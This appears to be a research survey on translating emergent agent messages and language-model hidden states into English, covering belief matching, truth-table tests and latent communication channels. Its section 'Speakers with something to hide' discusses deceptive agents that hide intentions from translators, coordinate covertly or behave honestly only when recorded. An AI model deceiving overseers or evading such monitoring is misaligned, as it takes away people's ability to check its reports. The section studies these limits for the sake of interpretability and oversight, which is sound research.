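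Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2017 experiments, though most of the materials are available. Andreas and colleagues released their code, the driving data and the server that ran the driving games, and the colour survey is public. The bird test is harder to repeat. In the README, Andreas mentions trying to work out where the file of bird annotations came from, and asks anyone who wants to run the bird experiments to get in touch.

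The closest later work, by Levy and colleagues, tests a different method. Their agents describe photographs in messages of six symbols from an alphabet of 64. The translator is a language model that has already learned English. It then learns to translate using separate sets of agents' messages and English captions, without being told which ones belong to the same photograph. It produces whole sentences, whereas the 2017 translator chooses from a list.

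Levy and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt, to their knowledge, to translate such messages without parallel data, and they count the 2017 method among those that need it. Andreas and colleagues say they had no parallel data either. The two groups disagree about what counts as parallel. The 2017 method never receives a vector paired with its correct translation, but it connects vectors and phrases through the states in which they occur. The later system doesn't use that connection.

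The two studies also define success differently. Levy and colleagues compare each translation with five human captions of the photograph. Their translations score between 6 and 9 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of shared word sequences, against less than 0.1 for a random baseline. They report that the translations usually get the main objects right but miss some of the details. A translation can score well by mentioning a giraffe, even if all ten photographs in the game show giraffes and the agents' message was about something else. Such a translation would fail the 2017 guessing test, because the word "giraffe" doesn't help a listener choose between two giraffes.

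## Finding "not", "and" and "or" in message vectors

Belief matching translates each message as a single unit. It might translate one vector as "red" and another as "not red", but it doesn't show whether the vectors are related in any regular way, as the two phrases are. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) looked for such regularities in a network that had learned a game about sets of objects. This required pairs of vectors and English expressions with the same meaning, which they found by comparing truth tables instead of beliefs.

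### The GenX game

The human data, called GenX, come from *Learning Distributions over Logical Forms for Referring Expression Generation* (FitzGerald, Artzi and Zettlemoyer, 2013). The researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers photographs of toys and other small objects, some of them circled, and asked the workers to complete the sentence "Please pick up ..." as if instructing a robot. They collected twenty answers for each scene. For one scene with 11 objects, seven answers listed the colours to take, as in "the red, green, yellow and orange toys", and the other thirteen specified what to leave out, as in "all but the black and blue ones".

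Most of the expressions come with a logical form, a formula that a computer can evaluate on any scene. The logical form is useful because English words can mislead, as in "the green and red toys", which means every toy that is green *or* red and so has "or" in its logical form. A parser, a program that turns sentences into formulas, produced most of the logical forms, and about one in twenty of those was wrong. The version that Andreas and Klein used has 4,170 expressions for 273 scenes, slightly more than in the 2013 paper.

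In the game, the speaker sees a scene of 1 to 20 objects, some of them marked. The listener sees the scene but not the marks, and has to mark the same objects. Andreas and Klein trained a recurrent network, the encoder, to read the scene and the marks and output a vector of 64 numbers. For each object, a second network, the decoder, takes this vector and the object's features and outputs whether to mark it. The pair trained on randomly generated scenes, without any English, and became nearly perfect at the game.

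### Truth tables across scenes

Suppose a scene contains a red square, a red circle and a blue triangle, and the speaker has to pick out the two red objects. At least four descriptions work. They come apart only when a listener applies them to other objects:

| Description | Original scene | Green triangle | Red triangle | Blue circle | Yellow star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | correct | no | yes | no | no |
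| "not blue" | correct | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "not triangles" | correct | no | no | yes | yes |
| "squares or circles" | correct | no | no | yes | no |

A vector from a well-trained encoder also picks out the right objects in the original scene, so it agrees there with all four descriptions. That agreement shows only that the network is good at the game. To find out which description the vector resembles, Andreas and Klein did the following:

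1. Run the encoder on a scene and keep its vector.
2. Swap in a different scene from the dataset, leaving the vector as it is.
3. Record which objects in the new scene the decoder marks.
4. Repeat this for more scenes, which gives a table of yes and no answers.
5. Evaluate a human expression's logical form on the same scenes and compare the two tables.

If the tables are identical, the vector and the expression count as having the same meaning. This is Davidson's idea of truth conditions again, but with yes and no answers instead of the probabilities that belief matching uses. The expression's wording doesn't matter, and in their talk slides Andreas and Klein show that "not the red squares" and "not red or not square" have different formulas but the same table.

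The test is approximate, because two rules that differ only on a rare kind of object will look identical if no sampled scene contains that kind. It also suits this decoder, which classifies each object separately and so treats a red triangle the same way whatever else is in the scene. Every vector therefore acts as a rule that accepts some kinds of object and rejects others, and none can express a meaning that depends on the rest of the scene, such as "the odd one out".

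### Do the vectors mean what people would say?

Andreas and Klein compared three ways of predicting the decoder's answers. The random theory predicts at random. The literal theory treats the vector as just a list of the original targets, so it accepts only objects that exactly match one. The human theory uses the logical form that people most often gave for the original scene. The table shows how often each theory was right about single objects, every object in a scene, and every object in the whole table.

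| Theory | Objects | Scenes | Whole tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Literal | 74% | 27% | 5% |
| Human | 92% | 63% | 35% |

The literal theory's poor results show that the vectors aren't just lists of the objects to pick out. A network that had to pick out a red square and a red circle would often also accept a red triangle, as a person who had said "red" would.

If each scene had an independent 63% chance of matching, a table of only ten scenes would match completely about 1% of the time, far less than the observed 35%. The matches must therefore be concentrated in certain messages, which suggests that some vectors mean exactly what the human expression means while others follow a different rule.

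A vector can fail the test and still express a rule that people use. In the scene with 11 objects, only six of the twenty answers had the most common logical form, so a vector that meant "not brown or blue" would fail even though several people had said exactly that. Errors by the parser would also lower the scores.

However, the network's input already described each object by labelled attributes. In GenX these include colour and shape, for which English has ordinary words. The result therefore doesn't show that a network would form the same categories from raw photographs.

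### A linear map for "not"

Andreas and Klein used this test to look for a regular relation between the vector for an expression and the vector for its negation. They searched the training data for pairs of vectors, f and f′, where f had the same table as some human expression and f′ had the same table as that expression's negation. Examples from the slides are "all the red shapes" with "everything but red", and "green squares" with "not green squares".

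They then fitted a single matrix N to all the pairs by least squares:

N = the matrix that minimizes Σ ‖N f − f′‖².

N is a 64-by-64 grid of weights, and each number in N f is a weighted sum of the numbers in f. Restricting the search to linear maps makes the result informative. Andreas (2019) points out in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* that if any rule for combining parts is allowed and every input has its own description, some rule will always fit perfectly, even if the code has no structure.

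To test the negation matrix N, Andreas and Klein took new vectors that matched known expressions, multiplied them by N and gave the results to the decoder. The decoder's answers agreed with the negated expression for 97% of objects, 81% of scenes and 45% of whole tables. A map fitted to "red" and "not red" would be useless for other expressions if the network had scattered its meanings at random. When they plotted the vectors in two dimensions, negation looked roughly like a reflection through a central point, with "every thing that is red" on one side and "all the toys that are not red" on the other.

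### "Or" and "and" are less regular

The other two operations combine two vectors, f and f′, into a third, f″. Their order shouldn't matter, so Andreas and Klein applied the same matrix to both and added the results:

M = the matrix that minimizes Σ ‖M f + M f′ − f″‖².

They fitted one such matrix for "or" and another for "and". The literal theory again provides a comparison:

| Operation | Objects | Scenes | Whole tables | Literal theory, objects | Literal theory, whole tables |
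|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not | 97% | 81% | 45% | 50% | 3% |
| Or | 92% | 54% | 19% | 58% | 1% |
| And | 90% | 56% | 37% | 81% | 1% |

The 90% object score for "and" is the least striking, because the literal theory already reaches 81%. An expression such as "red squares" fits so few kinds of object that a list of examples works nearly as well as the rule. The whole tables are better evidence, and on them "and" scores almost twice as high as "or".

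Andreas and Klein conclude that the network has some counterpart to "and" and to "or", but that a linear map doesn't always approximate it well. A short argument that isn't in their paper shows why linear maps couldn't be exact for both. "Red or red" means "red", so an exact map for "or" would need M f + M f = f, which makes M f half of f. "Red and red" also means "red", so the map for "and" would have to halve f too. Both operations would then produce the average of the two vectors, and "red or square" would be the same vector as "red and square". The fitted maps can still work fairly well because the decoder responds the same way to many different vectors, so a map only has to be close enough. "Not" doesn't have this problem, because some linear maps, such as reflections, return the original vector when applied twice.

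All three results apply only to vectors that had an exact match among the human expressions. The structure of the remaining messages is unknown. The paper also doesn't report how many pairs each fit used, or whether a second network trained from a different starting point would give similar maps.

### Truth tables or beliefs

The truth-table test interprets a vector by how the actual listener responds to it, while belief matching uses the situations in which a speaker sends it. This difference matters when the listener doesn't respond as an ideal one would. Using the listener's responses also makes the experiments with N and M possible. The researchers computed N f themselves, and the encoder may never have sent it, so there may be no situations from which to infer its meaning, but the decoder can still respond to it.

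This is the behaviour test described earlier, repeated in many scenes. That test went wrong in the shapes game, where the listener had only two levers. In GenX the listener marks every object separately, so its marks across many scenes reveal nearly everything the message can convey.

The truth-table test suits few games. In the driving game, the listener turns, moves or waits, and a table of those actions wouldn't distinguish "I'm in the intersection" from "my brakes have failed". The test also needs a logical form for each human expression, so that a computer can work out what the expression would pick out in scenes its author never saw. It isn't clear what formula would represent "you first", but belief matching can use the phrase without one.

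### What later work found

The choice of game also affects whether there is any structure to find. *Paying Attention to Function Words* (2019) proves that, roughly, if the receiver only has to recover one target object from a fixed set, it does best to read a complex signal as a conjunction of its parts, like "red" plus "square". Such a language doesn't need words like "not" or "or". In GenX, the receiver has to recover a set of objects, and people often describe a set by what it excludes.

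Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, also trained agents on sets, this time with messages of up to five symbols. To learn each operation, they trained a small language model that takes, for example, the messages for "yellow" and "triangle" and produces one for "yellow and triangle". This allows far more complicated rules than a matrix does. They then gave the listener messages constructed this way for held-out combinations. The listener classified 65% to 70% of objects correctly, depending on the game, compared with 84% to 86% for the speaker's own messages and 56% for the most similar existing message. Chance was 50%. The messages therefore had some structure, but it was not always readable. One speaker's message for "green and triangle" reused symbols from "green" and none from "triangle".

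Codes with regular structure can also perform poorly. Andreas trained 100 pairs of agents and measured how well simple parts could account for each pair's messages. Pairs with more regular codes lost less reward on new objects, but they also tended to earn less overall. Many of the most regular codes were trivial, such as one that used the same message whatever the speaker saw.

Language models also represent "not" in a consistent way, though unlike the GenX network they have seen the word often in training. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared a model's internal vectors for questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with those for the same questions containing "not". In one model, adding "not" shifted the vector in much the same direction each time, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean shift (1 would mean identical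 directions). Subtracting the mean shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The shift differs from the reflection in GenX because repeating it moves the vector further from its starting point instead of back to it.

A shift can't be the whole mechanism. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that "not" carries no information about the answer until the model combines it with the word it negates. In two models, they found that this combination produces something new, such as "not gas" promoting "solid". They saw signs of this in over 80% of their examples, and in over 30% they saw signs that the model directly suppressed the negated concept.

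### Operations inside operations

People can nest "not", "and" and "or" freely, as in "everything except the red squares and the blue circles". Andreas and Klein didn't test applying one map to the output of another. They did negate "green squares", which already has two parts, but they applied N to the encoder's own vector for it rather than to a vector that M had produced. One test would be to check that negating "red or square" gives the same table as joining "not red" and "not square" with the map for "and", as the rules of logic require. Since each map gets more than half of the whole tables wrong, the errors might well accumulate.

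Mu and Goodman went further by including concepts such as "not red and not square", which put one learned operation inside another. They left longer cases such as "green or (blue and triangle)" for future work. Their procedure can't train an operation on its own output, which rules out an "and" inside another "and".

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a different kind of structure, the order of items in a list or sentence. They approximated a network's vector as a sum of parts, each tying an item to its position. They then gave the approximation to the network's own decoder, much as Andreas and Klein did with N f. In ten recurrent networks trained to reverse lists of up to six letters, the decoder produced the whole list correctly at least 99.98% of the time. It did badly when given an approximation that kept the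 letters but dropped their order.

They also tried this on seven language models, using the vector at the full stop after a sentence and a separately trained decoder. Identifying each word by its position counted from both ends of the sentence worked much better than using its place in the grammatical tree. Those vectors seem to record mainly word order, and a reader would still have to work out from that order which words a "not" applies to.

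## Where belief matching fails

The translator returns a phrase for every message, including messages it can't translate. Whether the phrase is right depends on five assumptions:

1. The phrase list contains an equivalent of the message.
2. The receiver uses what the message conveys.
3. The speaker state covers everything the message is about.
4. People have played the same game, and the translator can sample its states.
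5. The speaker has no reason to deceive.

The score q tests only the first of these, and with the published weights it does so badly.

### Messages with no human equivalent

An agent might tell birds apart by something no person would mention, such as how coarse the photograph's texture is. Suppose the listener sees photographs of one large bird and one small one. The agent's vector always refers to the photograph with the coarser texture, which shows the large bird half the time. People say "large bird" nine times as often for the large bird as for the small one, "small bird" nine times as often for the small one as for the large one, and "a bird" equally often for both.

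None of these phrases conveys anything about texture. A listener who hears "large bird" and picks the large one is right half the time, no better than after "a bird". Yet the published score is 0.33 for both "large bird" and "small bird" and 0.69 for "a bird", so the translator, which picks the lowest score, chooses one of the two opposite phrases. This is the same gap as in the proof of Proposition 1, since the published weights mostly leave out the cases where "large bird" misleads. With the repaired weights, "large bird" and "small bird" both score 1.20, and the translator picks "a bird", which scores 0.69.

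One remedy is to reject any translation whose score is above a threshold. A natural threshold is the score of an empty phrase, which leaves the listener's belief unchanged. In the earlier driving example, the empty phrase was "sorry", with a score of 0.46, so "inside" passes with 0.004 and "going" fails with 0.52. In the bird example, no phrase scores below 0.69, so the translator should report that it found no translation. The test works only with the repaired weights, since "large bird" would pass with the published ones.

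A phrase can pass and still be a poor match. As a translation of "hexagon", an empty phrase scores 1.10 and a perfect one would score 0. "Many" scores 0.69, so it closes only 37% of that gap. Printing this percentage beside each phrase would help readers judge how far to trust it.

### Agents that succeed without human concepts

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found agents whose codes may well have no human equivalent. They rebuilt Lazaridou and colleagues' reference game with a vocabulary of 100 symbols. In one version, the sender and receiver saw the same two photographs. In the other, they saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so each might see a different beaver, which should encourage them to communicate about kinds. They trained 100 pairs of agents on each version. With the same photographs, 96 pairs were right at least 80% of the time,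 compared with only 19 pairs with different photographs.

The agents' input came from a network already trained to recognise objects, so photographs of similar things had similar inputs. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar every two test photographs were in the input, inside the sender and inside the receiver, and correlated the three sets of similarities. In successful pairs that had trained on the same photographs, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but each had a correlation of only 0.33 with the input's. Two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 inside the sender. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone was 0.02 in the input and 0.94 inside the sender.

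The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. The table shows how often the best pair from each version picked the right input, where guessing would give 50%:

| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents compare low-level properties of the two inputs and have not learned concepts such as "dog" or "chair". The noise test is strong evidence that the code can work without such concepts, but it doesn't show that the symbols are unrelated to them. When two agents see different beavers, they can succeed only by using something that photographs of beavers tend to share, even if only the colour of the background.

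They also found that the sender's most likely symbol changed in over 99% of noise pairs when they made the other input the target, and took this as a sign that the sender compares the two inputs instead of naming one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a receiver that sees the same two inputs can't find the target if the symbol stays the same, so any successful code must change the symbol on most pairs.

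Belief matching would translate these symbols anyway. Nobody has described the noise, but a fitted model of human speech gives every phrase some probability for any input, so the translator could return "beaver" for a symbol about pure noise. A score threshold may not help if the agents' property correlates with a human concept in the photographs. If large birds usually had coarse textures, "large bird" would score well for a symbol about coarse texture, and someone would have to test the agents on large birds with smooth textures or small birds with coarse ones.

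Newer methods have the same difficulty. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, group an agent's messages by the attributes of the images and look for symbols that stay constant within a group. In a game with drawings of two shapes, they found a message that meant both shapes were filled but different. They could find it only because "both filled" was on their list of attributes. In a second game, with photographs of people, animals and round objects, agents picked the right image about 95% of the time, yet their messages barely correlated with the listed attributes.

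Levy and colleagues translate messages into whole sentences, which can mention things that aren't in the photograph. One translation ended with "and a mouse" when there was no mouse. They suggest that the translator had learned to write captions of a certain length and filled the remaining space. On an automatic measure of how well a text fits an image, their best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for human captions and 0.15 for translations of random messages. The agents that had to tell apart photographs of the same kind of object used the fewest symbols. Levy and colleagues suspect that these agents communicated about features such as camera angle, background and size, but the translator still turned their messages into ordinary captions.

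### Informative messages that nobody uses

The induced belief is what an ideal listener would conclude, and the actual receiver plays no part in computing it.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) distinguishes two requirements for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if receiving a message changes its behaviour. Belief matching needs only positive signalling. If a car sends a certain vector mainly when it is inside the intersection, the translation will be "inside" even if the other car ignores every message. An engineer who read the transcript after a collision would wrongly conclude that the other car had known of the danger and driven on anyway.

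Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to send informative messages that their receivers ignore. Two agents played a game in which each could send a symbol before choosing an action. Both could see the payoff tables, which changed at random every round. The symbols came to predict the sender's next action, but changing the symbol had almost no effect on the receiver's choice in 89% of games with two actions per player and 99.9% of games with eight.

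The researchers then trained new agents while replacing every symbol with a random one before it arrived, so the original symbols couldn't possibly help anyone. They still predicted the sender's actions equally well, with a mutual information of 0.198, compared with 0.202 in the normal game. (Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero if they are unrelated.)

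The symbols varied with the agent's actions because the same network layers produced both. Training had organised those layers around choosing an action, so even an untrained symbol output reflected that choice. When Lowe and colleagues gave the symbols a separate network, the mutual information between symbol and action fell to 0.028. The receivers also had little reason to use the symbols, because the payoff tables already let them predict the other player's action about as well as the symbols did.

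The 2017 agents might have the same problem, since a single network outputs both their actions and their messages. This isn't a concern in the colour and bird games because, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out, agents can succeed at such games only by establishing a code. In the driving game, however, an agent can often reach its goal without listening. Its reward was somewhat higher with translated human messages than with random ones, which suggests that it listened at least some of the time.

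An agent can also respond to messages in some situations and ignore them in others. In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021) trained a navigator to find coloured objects in simulated houses with help from a second agent that had a map. With three objects to find, the navigator found 26% of them on its own and 63% when the agents exchanged vectors of two numbers. The helper's messages varied with the direction of the object, and Patel and colleagues interpret them as "goal is close in front of you" and "goal is behind you".

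When the object was in view, the helper kept sending the same kinds of message, but the navigator no longer used them. Replacing these messages with random ones did not affect its performance. When the researchers put a wrong object in the house without changing the helper's map, the navigator found only 29% of its goals, apparently because it relied on what it saw over the messages it received. A transcript with "goal is close in front of you" at every step would not show that the navigator had stopped using the messages.

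Belief matching partly addresses this problem by accounting for the listener's context. If the navigator can already see the object, no message should change an ideal listener's belief about where it is, so every phrase scores zero in that context. Someone who notices this can tell that the message was redundant. But the score can't show whether a receiver ignores new information.

### Changing the message and watching the receiver

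The remedy is an experiment on the receiver. To measure what they call the causal influence of communication, Lowe and colleagues hold the receiver's observation fixed, vary the message and measure how much the receiver's action probabilities change. They warn against replacing messages with zeros, because a network may behave strangely when given an input that was absent from its training, even if its usual messages contain nothing useful. A real message from another occasion is a better replacement.

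The choice of messages to compare also matters. A receiver that treats any message as a signal to start moving meets the definition of positive listening without using the message's content. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) therefore count how many other messages would have changed the receiver's response.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applied this kind of test to language models that pass each other internal vectors instead of text. One model worked on a mathematics problem and sent its vectors to another, which gave the answer. The researchers compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the right message, and with a message the sender produced for a different problem. The table splits the message's total effect, in percentage points, into the part that remained when the message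 was for a different problem and the part that depended on having the right message. GSM8K and MATH-500 are sets of mathematics problems, and 4B and 8B are the model sizes, in billions of parameters.

| Model and test | Total effect | Remained with the wrong message | Depended on the right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| 8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |

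In the first row, the message's content helped but the mere presence of a message did harm, so the channel appears to do nothing overall. In the last row, more than half of the improvement was unrelated to the problem the sender had worked on, so even a perfect translation of the vectors would not explain that part. The GSM8K estimates are based on only 100 problems for the smaller model and 60 for the larger one.

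*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of messages whose content changed the receiver's answers. A diffusion language model writes by repeatedly revising a whole masked text, and one model sent another a message of four vectors while both were still revising. In one task, the models had to combine facts that the researchers had split between them. The receiver was right 72.9% of the time with the correct message, 9.3% with a message from another example and 8.6% with none. When the researchers changed one of the sender's facts, the receiver switched to the answer that the new fact implied in 72.9% of cases. On science questions with eight possible answers, the receiver's accuracy was 80.8% with the correct message, 72.6% with no message and 46.8% with a message from the wrong question.

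Gazzaev and colleagues point out that they showed the receiver used the vectors' content without translating them. A translation can't show that the receiver used the message, so the two methods work best together. If belief matching translates one vector as "inside" and another as "clear", an experimenter can swap them and check whether the receiving car drives on more often after the second. If it does, the car is using the messages, and the translations are at least roughly right about what it takes from them.

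A more direct approach is to read the belief from the receiver itself. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) describes a listener that maintains an internal belief about its surroundings, and a decoder that turns this belief into a picture. The paper shows these pictures for different messages, such as the end of a left corridor or the top of a right one. One could compare these beliefs with the ones that phrases induce in people, but only for agents that have such a decoder.

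### Two players with opposite codes

The 2017 formula for the induced belief also assumes that both players use messages the same way. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that two agents can coordinate perfectly even when they use messages differently. In its game, the sender sees a red or green state, and the receiver, in a separate environment, opens or closes a switch. Neither sees what the other sees or does, but both get the same reward, and each agent plays both roles during a run.

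Suppose opening the switch is right for red and closing it is right for green. Agent 1 sends "bip" when it sees red, and agent 2 opens the switch. Agent 2 sends "bip" when it sees green, and agent 1 closes the switch. The agents always earn the reward, although "bip" means a different color depending on which agent sends it. Across 1,000 runs, pairs of agents reached the maximum average reward, but in about 40% of runs they had settled on opposite codes like these.

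If the two agents' messages were pooled, "bip" would appear equally often in both states and would seem to convey nothing. A translator fitted to agent 1 would reverse the meaning of every message from agent 2. Estimating p(z | x) separately for each speaker solves both problems and requires no change to the rest of the method.

Opposite codes make it harder to add a new partner. After Kondylidis and colleagues added a third agent to the pairs, the average reward recovered to only 0.80 out of 1. Groups that started with three agents, all playing with one another, reached 0.99 and nearly always shared a code. In such a group, every receiver has to understand two senders, so those two must use the signals in the same way. This is true of every two senders, so all three must agree.

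### Plans, requests and earlier turns

In the driving game, "after you" expresses a plan to wait, which isn't part of the speaker state.

Suppose a car at the edge of the junction is equally likely to wait or to go. The agent sends vector A when it is about to wait and vector B when it is about to go, and it sends neither anywhere else. People say "after you" and "me first" in the same two cases. For a translator that knows only the car's position, orientation, goal and map, all four messages mean "at the edge of the junction", so both phrases score zero for both vectors. The translator might well render B as "after you", and a driver who believed this would pull out in front of a moving car. Proposition 1 does not rule out this error, because the reward here also depends on what the speaker is about to do.

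One repair is to add the speaker's next few actions to the state. The recordings of agents and people already contain these actions, so they need no labelling. Vector A and "after you" would then both lead a listener to expect the car to wait. This helps less with requests such as "go ahead", which concern what the listener should do. Adding the listener's next action would help with those, but a message's meaning would then depend partly on whether the listener complied, which brings back some of the drawbacks of the behaviour test.

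Replies are a further problem, because p(z | x_a) leaves out the message the speaker has just received. This matters in another of Gazzaev and colleagues' tasks, where one model is told which of ten slots to look up, and the other is given the table of codes but not the slot. The first sends a request and the second replies. The first model was always right with both messages, compared with 10.8% of the time with a single exchange at the end.

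Suppose the table always contains the same ten codes in random order, and each slot is equally likely to be requested. Each code is then the right reply one time in ten, whatever the order. If the belief is calculated from the table alone, the reply appears to convey nothing, and an empty phrase counts as a perfect translation. If the speaker state and the listener context both include the request, the listener learns from the same reply exactly which code is in the requested slot.

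In Cope and Schoots's game, the whole code can depend on earlier turns. A teacher and a student see the same series of numbers, and the teacher sends a symbol with each one. The teacher then sees a number hidden from the student and sends a symbol for it. In one training method, the researchers shuffle the symbols at the start of every episode, so the agents must establish a new code each time.

With three numbers and three symbols, each symbol would stand for each number in a third of episodes. If a translator ignored the teaching phase, the symbols would appear meaningless, even if the student always answered correctly. Including the code (the assignment of symbols to numbers) in the state solves this but greatly increases the number of states. Three numbers and three symbols allow six possible codes, which makes 18 combinations of number and code. With eight numbers and eight symbols,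 there are 322,560 combinations.

### Games that people haven't played

Andreas and colleagues could hire people to drive cars around a grid, but many games that agents play don't suit people. Patel and colleagues' agents exchange four messages before every action, and each action only moves the navigator 25 centimetres or turns it 30 degrees. A person guiding someone through a house would say "it's behind you" once and then wait. Many steps in the transcripts would have no phrase, and the phrases that did appear would cover whole stretches of the route.

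People and agents may also spend their time in different states, even when they play the same game. Suppose people are equally likely to say "near the junction" whether they are approaching it or inside it, and never say it elsewhere, and that the agent sends a certain vector in the same way. People spend three times as long approaching the junction as inside it, while agents spend equal time on each. Belief matching uses one set of state frequencies for both languages, so the phrase and the vector match perfectly and q is zero.

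A listener who is used to human drivers will hear "near the junction" and believe that the car is approaching with probability 0.75, but for a trained car the correct probability is 0.5. Calculating the belief induced by the vector from the trained cars' frequencies, and the belief induced by the phrase from the human drivers' frequencies, would raise the divergence from zero to 0.14 and show that the phrase is slightly misleading. Alternatively, the listener could learn how trained cars drive, and then the single set of frequencies would be right.

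Levy and colleagues use captions instead of game transcripts, so they don't need human players. As a check, they trained the same system to translate Chinese captions into English. Its score on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, was 5.65, slightly lower than its scores on the agents' messages.

Without the link between messages and states, however, no score could flag a bad translation. For future work, Levy and colleagues suggest translating a message into English and back, then giving the result to the original receiver. If the receiver no longer picks the right image, the translation has lost something that mattered. Success would be harder to interpret, because the receiver could still pick the right image after a misleading English translation if the return translation reversed its mistakes.

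### Speakers with something to hide

*Reflections on Neuralese*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that methods like the 2017 one are meant for cooperative agents and would not expose a deceptive one. The post treats translation as recovering the context that produced a message. Suppose a user asks a language model to write secure code. One internal message might mean that the model will do so faithfully, and another that it will deceive the user. Both arise from the same request, so a translator that works as intended would map both to that request.

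This objection is correct if the speaker state includes only the request. A listener then learns only that the user asked for secure code from either message, so both induce the same belief and get the same translation. The same problem arises with "after you" and "me first", though the stakes are higher here. If the state also includes what the model intends to do, the two messages induce opposite beliefs, and belief matching can distinguish them. The objection therefore applies to a particular choice of state variables rather than to the comparison of beliefs.

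Intentions are hard to include, however, because nobody can observe them directly. Researchers could use the outcome instead, such as whether the finished program contains a security hole. This would separate the two messages if reviewers reliably found the holes, but it would treat an honest mistake as deception and a well-hidden flaw as honest work. Researchers could also train a model to deceive on tasks they choose, so that they know its intention each time. They would then have to show that other models use similar messages, which is doubtful given how much Levy and colleagues' codes varied between training runs.

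The translator also needs examples of how people express such intentions, and people who plan to deceive rarely say so. Suppose a speaker is deceptive one time in ten. Honest people always say "I'll do it properly". So do 99% of deceivers, but the other 1% tell an accomplice they are "going to trick them". Direct translation would render the deceptive message as "I'll do it properly", because people in the same position nearly always say that. Belief matching would render it as "going to trick them", because only deceivers say that, even though they rarely do.

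If the transcripts contained no such admissions, everyone in them would say "I'll do it properly" and the phrase would convey nothing about intentions. Its score for the deceptive message would be log 10, or about 2.3, the same as for an empty phrase. A translator with the threshold described earlier would report that it had no translation, which would at least alert a reader, but without the threshold it would return the reassuring phrase.

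A deceptive speaker could also adapt to the translator. If it sent the same message whether or not it meant to deceive, no translation could reveal its intention, but an accomplice couldn't learn that intention from the message either. So two agents that coordinate a deception through the channel have to vary their messages with their plans, which leaves a pattern that a translator could in principle detect.

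A deceptive agent may deceive only rarely. If it does so in one task out of 1,000, a record of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of containing no example. Even with one example, a model fitted to the agent's usual behaviour would probably treat the deceptive message as noise. And if the agent behaves honestly whenever someone is recording, the estimated p(z | x) will be accurate only for the recordings.

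## Translating the hidden states of language models

Belief matching works in small games because a program can sample the speaker's possible states, knows how common each one is and can try every phrase on a list. None of these conditions holds for a language model, where the equivalent of the speaker's state is the text the model has read so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens, and nobody knows how often each will occur. A list of a few hundred phrases can't cover everything a model might represent about a contract or a faulty program, so the translator has to compose its own sentences.

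A language model's internal vectors can also be too informative. They lack the noise of the 2017 agents' channel, and two different texts rarely produce exactly the same vector. An ideal listener could therefore often recover the text from the vector, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) cites studies that partly do this. The best translation under belief matching would then be the text itself, which wouldn't show how the model interpreted it. A useful translation requires someone to choose a coarser state, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request.

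The method could still work in small artificial tasks. In the lookup task of Gazzaev and colleagues, one model's message depends on which of ten slots it has to query. A researcher could record its messages for each slot, estimate p(z | x) and match the messages to phrases such as "slot four". No published study appears to have done this or otherwise applied belief matching to language-model agents.

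### How language-model agents exchange hidden states

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a vector called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's vector to give every possible next token a probability, picks one token and discards the rest of the information. Agents built from language models usually send each other the resulting text. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, present a system called Interlat that sends the vectors instead:

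1. The sender reads a task and writes a plan.
2. For each token of the plan, Interlat saves the last-layer hidden state from which the sender chose that token.
3. A small trained network, the adapter, rescales these vectors.
4. The receiver, called the actor, takes them as input in place of the plan's words and carries out the task.

The actor's training has three parts. The first rewards correct actions. The second rewards the actor for making different predictions after the right message than after a message from another task, which discourages it from ignoring the messages. The third keeps its predictions after the vectors close to those that follow from the same plan in words.

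Du and colleagues tested Interlat on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of two actor models completed.

| What the actor received | Qwen 7B, seen tasks | Qwen 7B, unseen tasks | Llama 8B, seen tasks | Llama 8B, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for this task | 70.5 | 65.4 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| The plan in words | 64.3 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 60.8 |
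| Hidden states from another task | 61.4 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 63.4 |
| Random vectors with matching mean and covariance | 65.7 | 64.9 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| Nothing | 62.1 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 58.4 |

The vectors beat the words in every column, and most of the gain disappears when the messages come from the wrong task. Du and colleagues conclude that the actor uses the content of the messages. The evidence for this is good for the Llama actor but weaker for the Qwen actor, which did almost as well on unseen tasks with random vectors as with real messages. A single agent trained on written plans also came close on unseen tasks, scoring 64.9% with Qwen and 70.8% with Llama.

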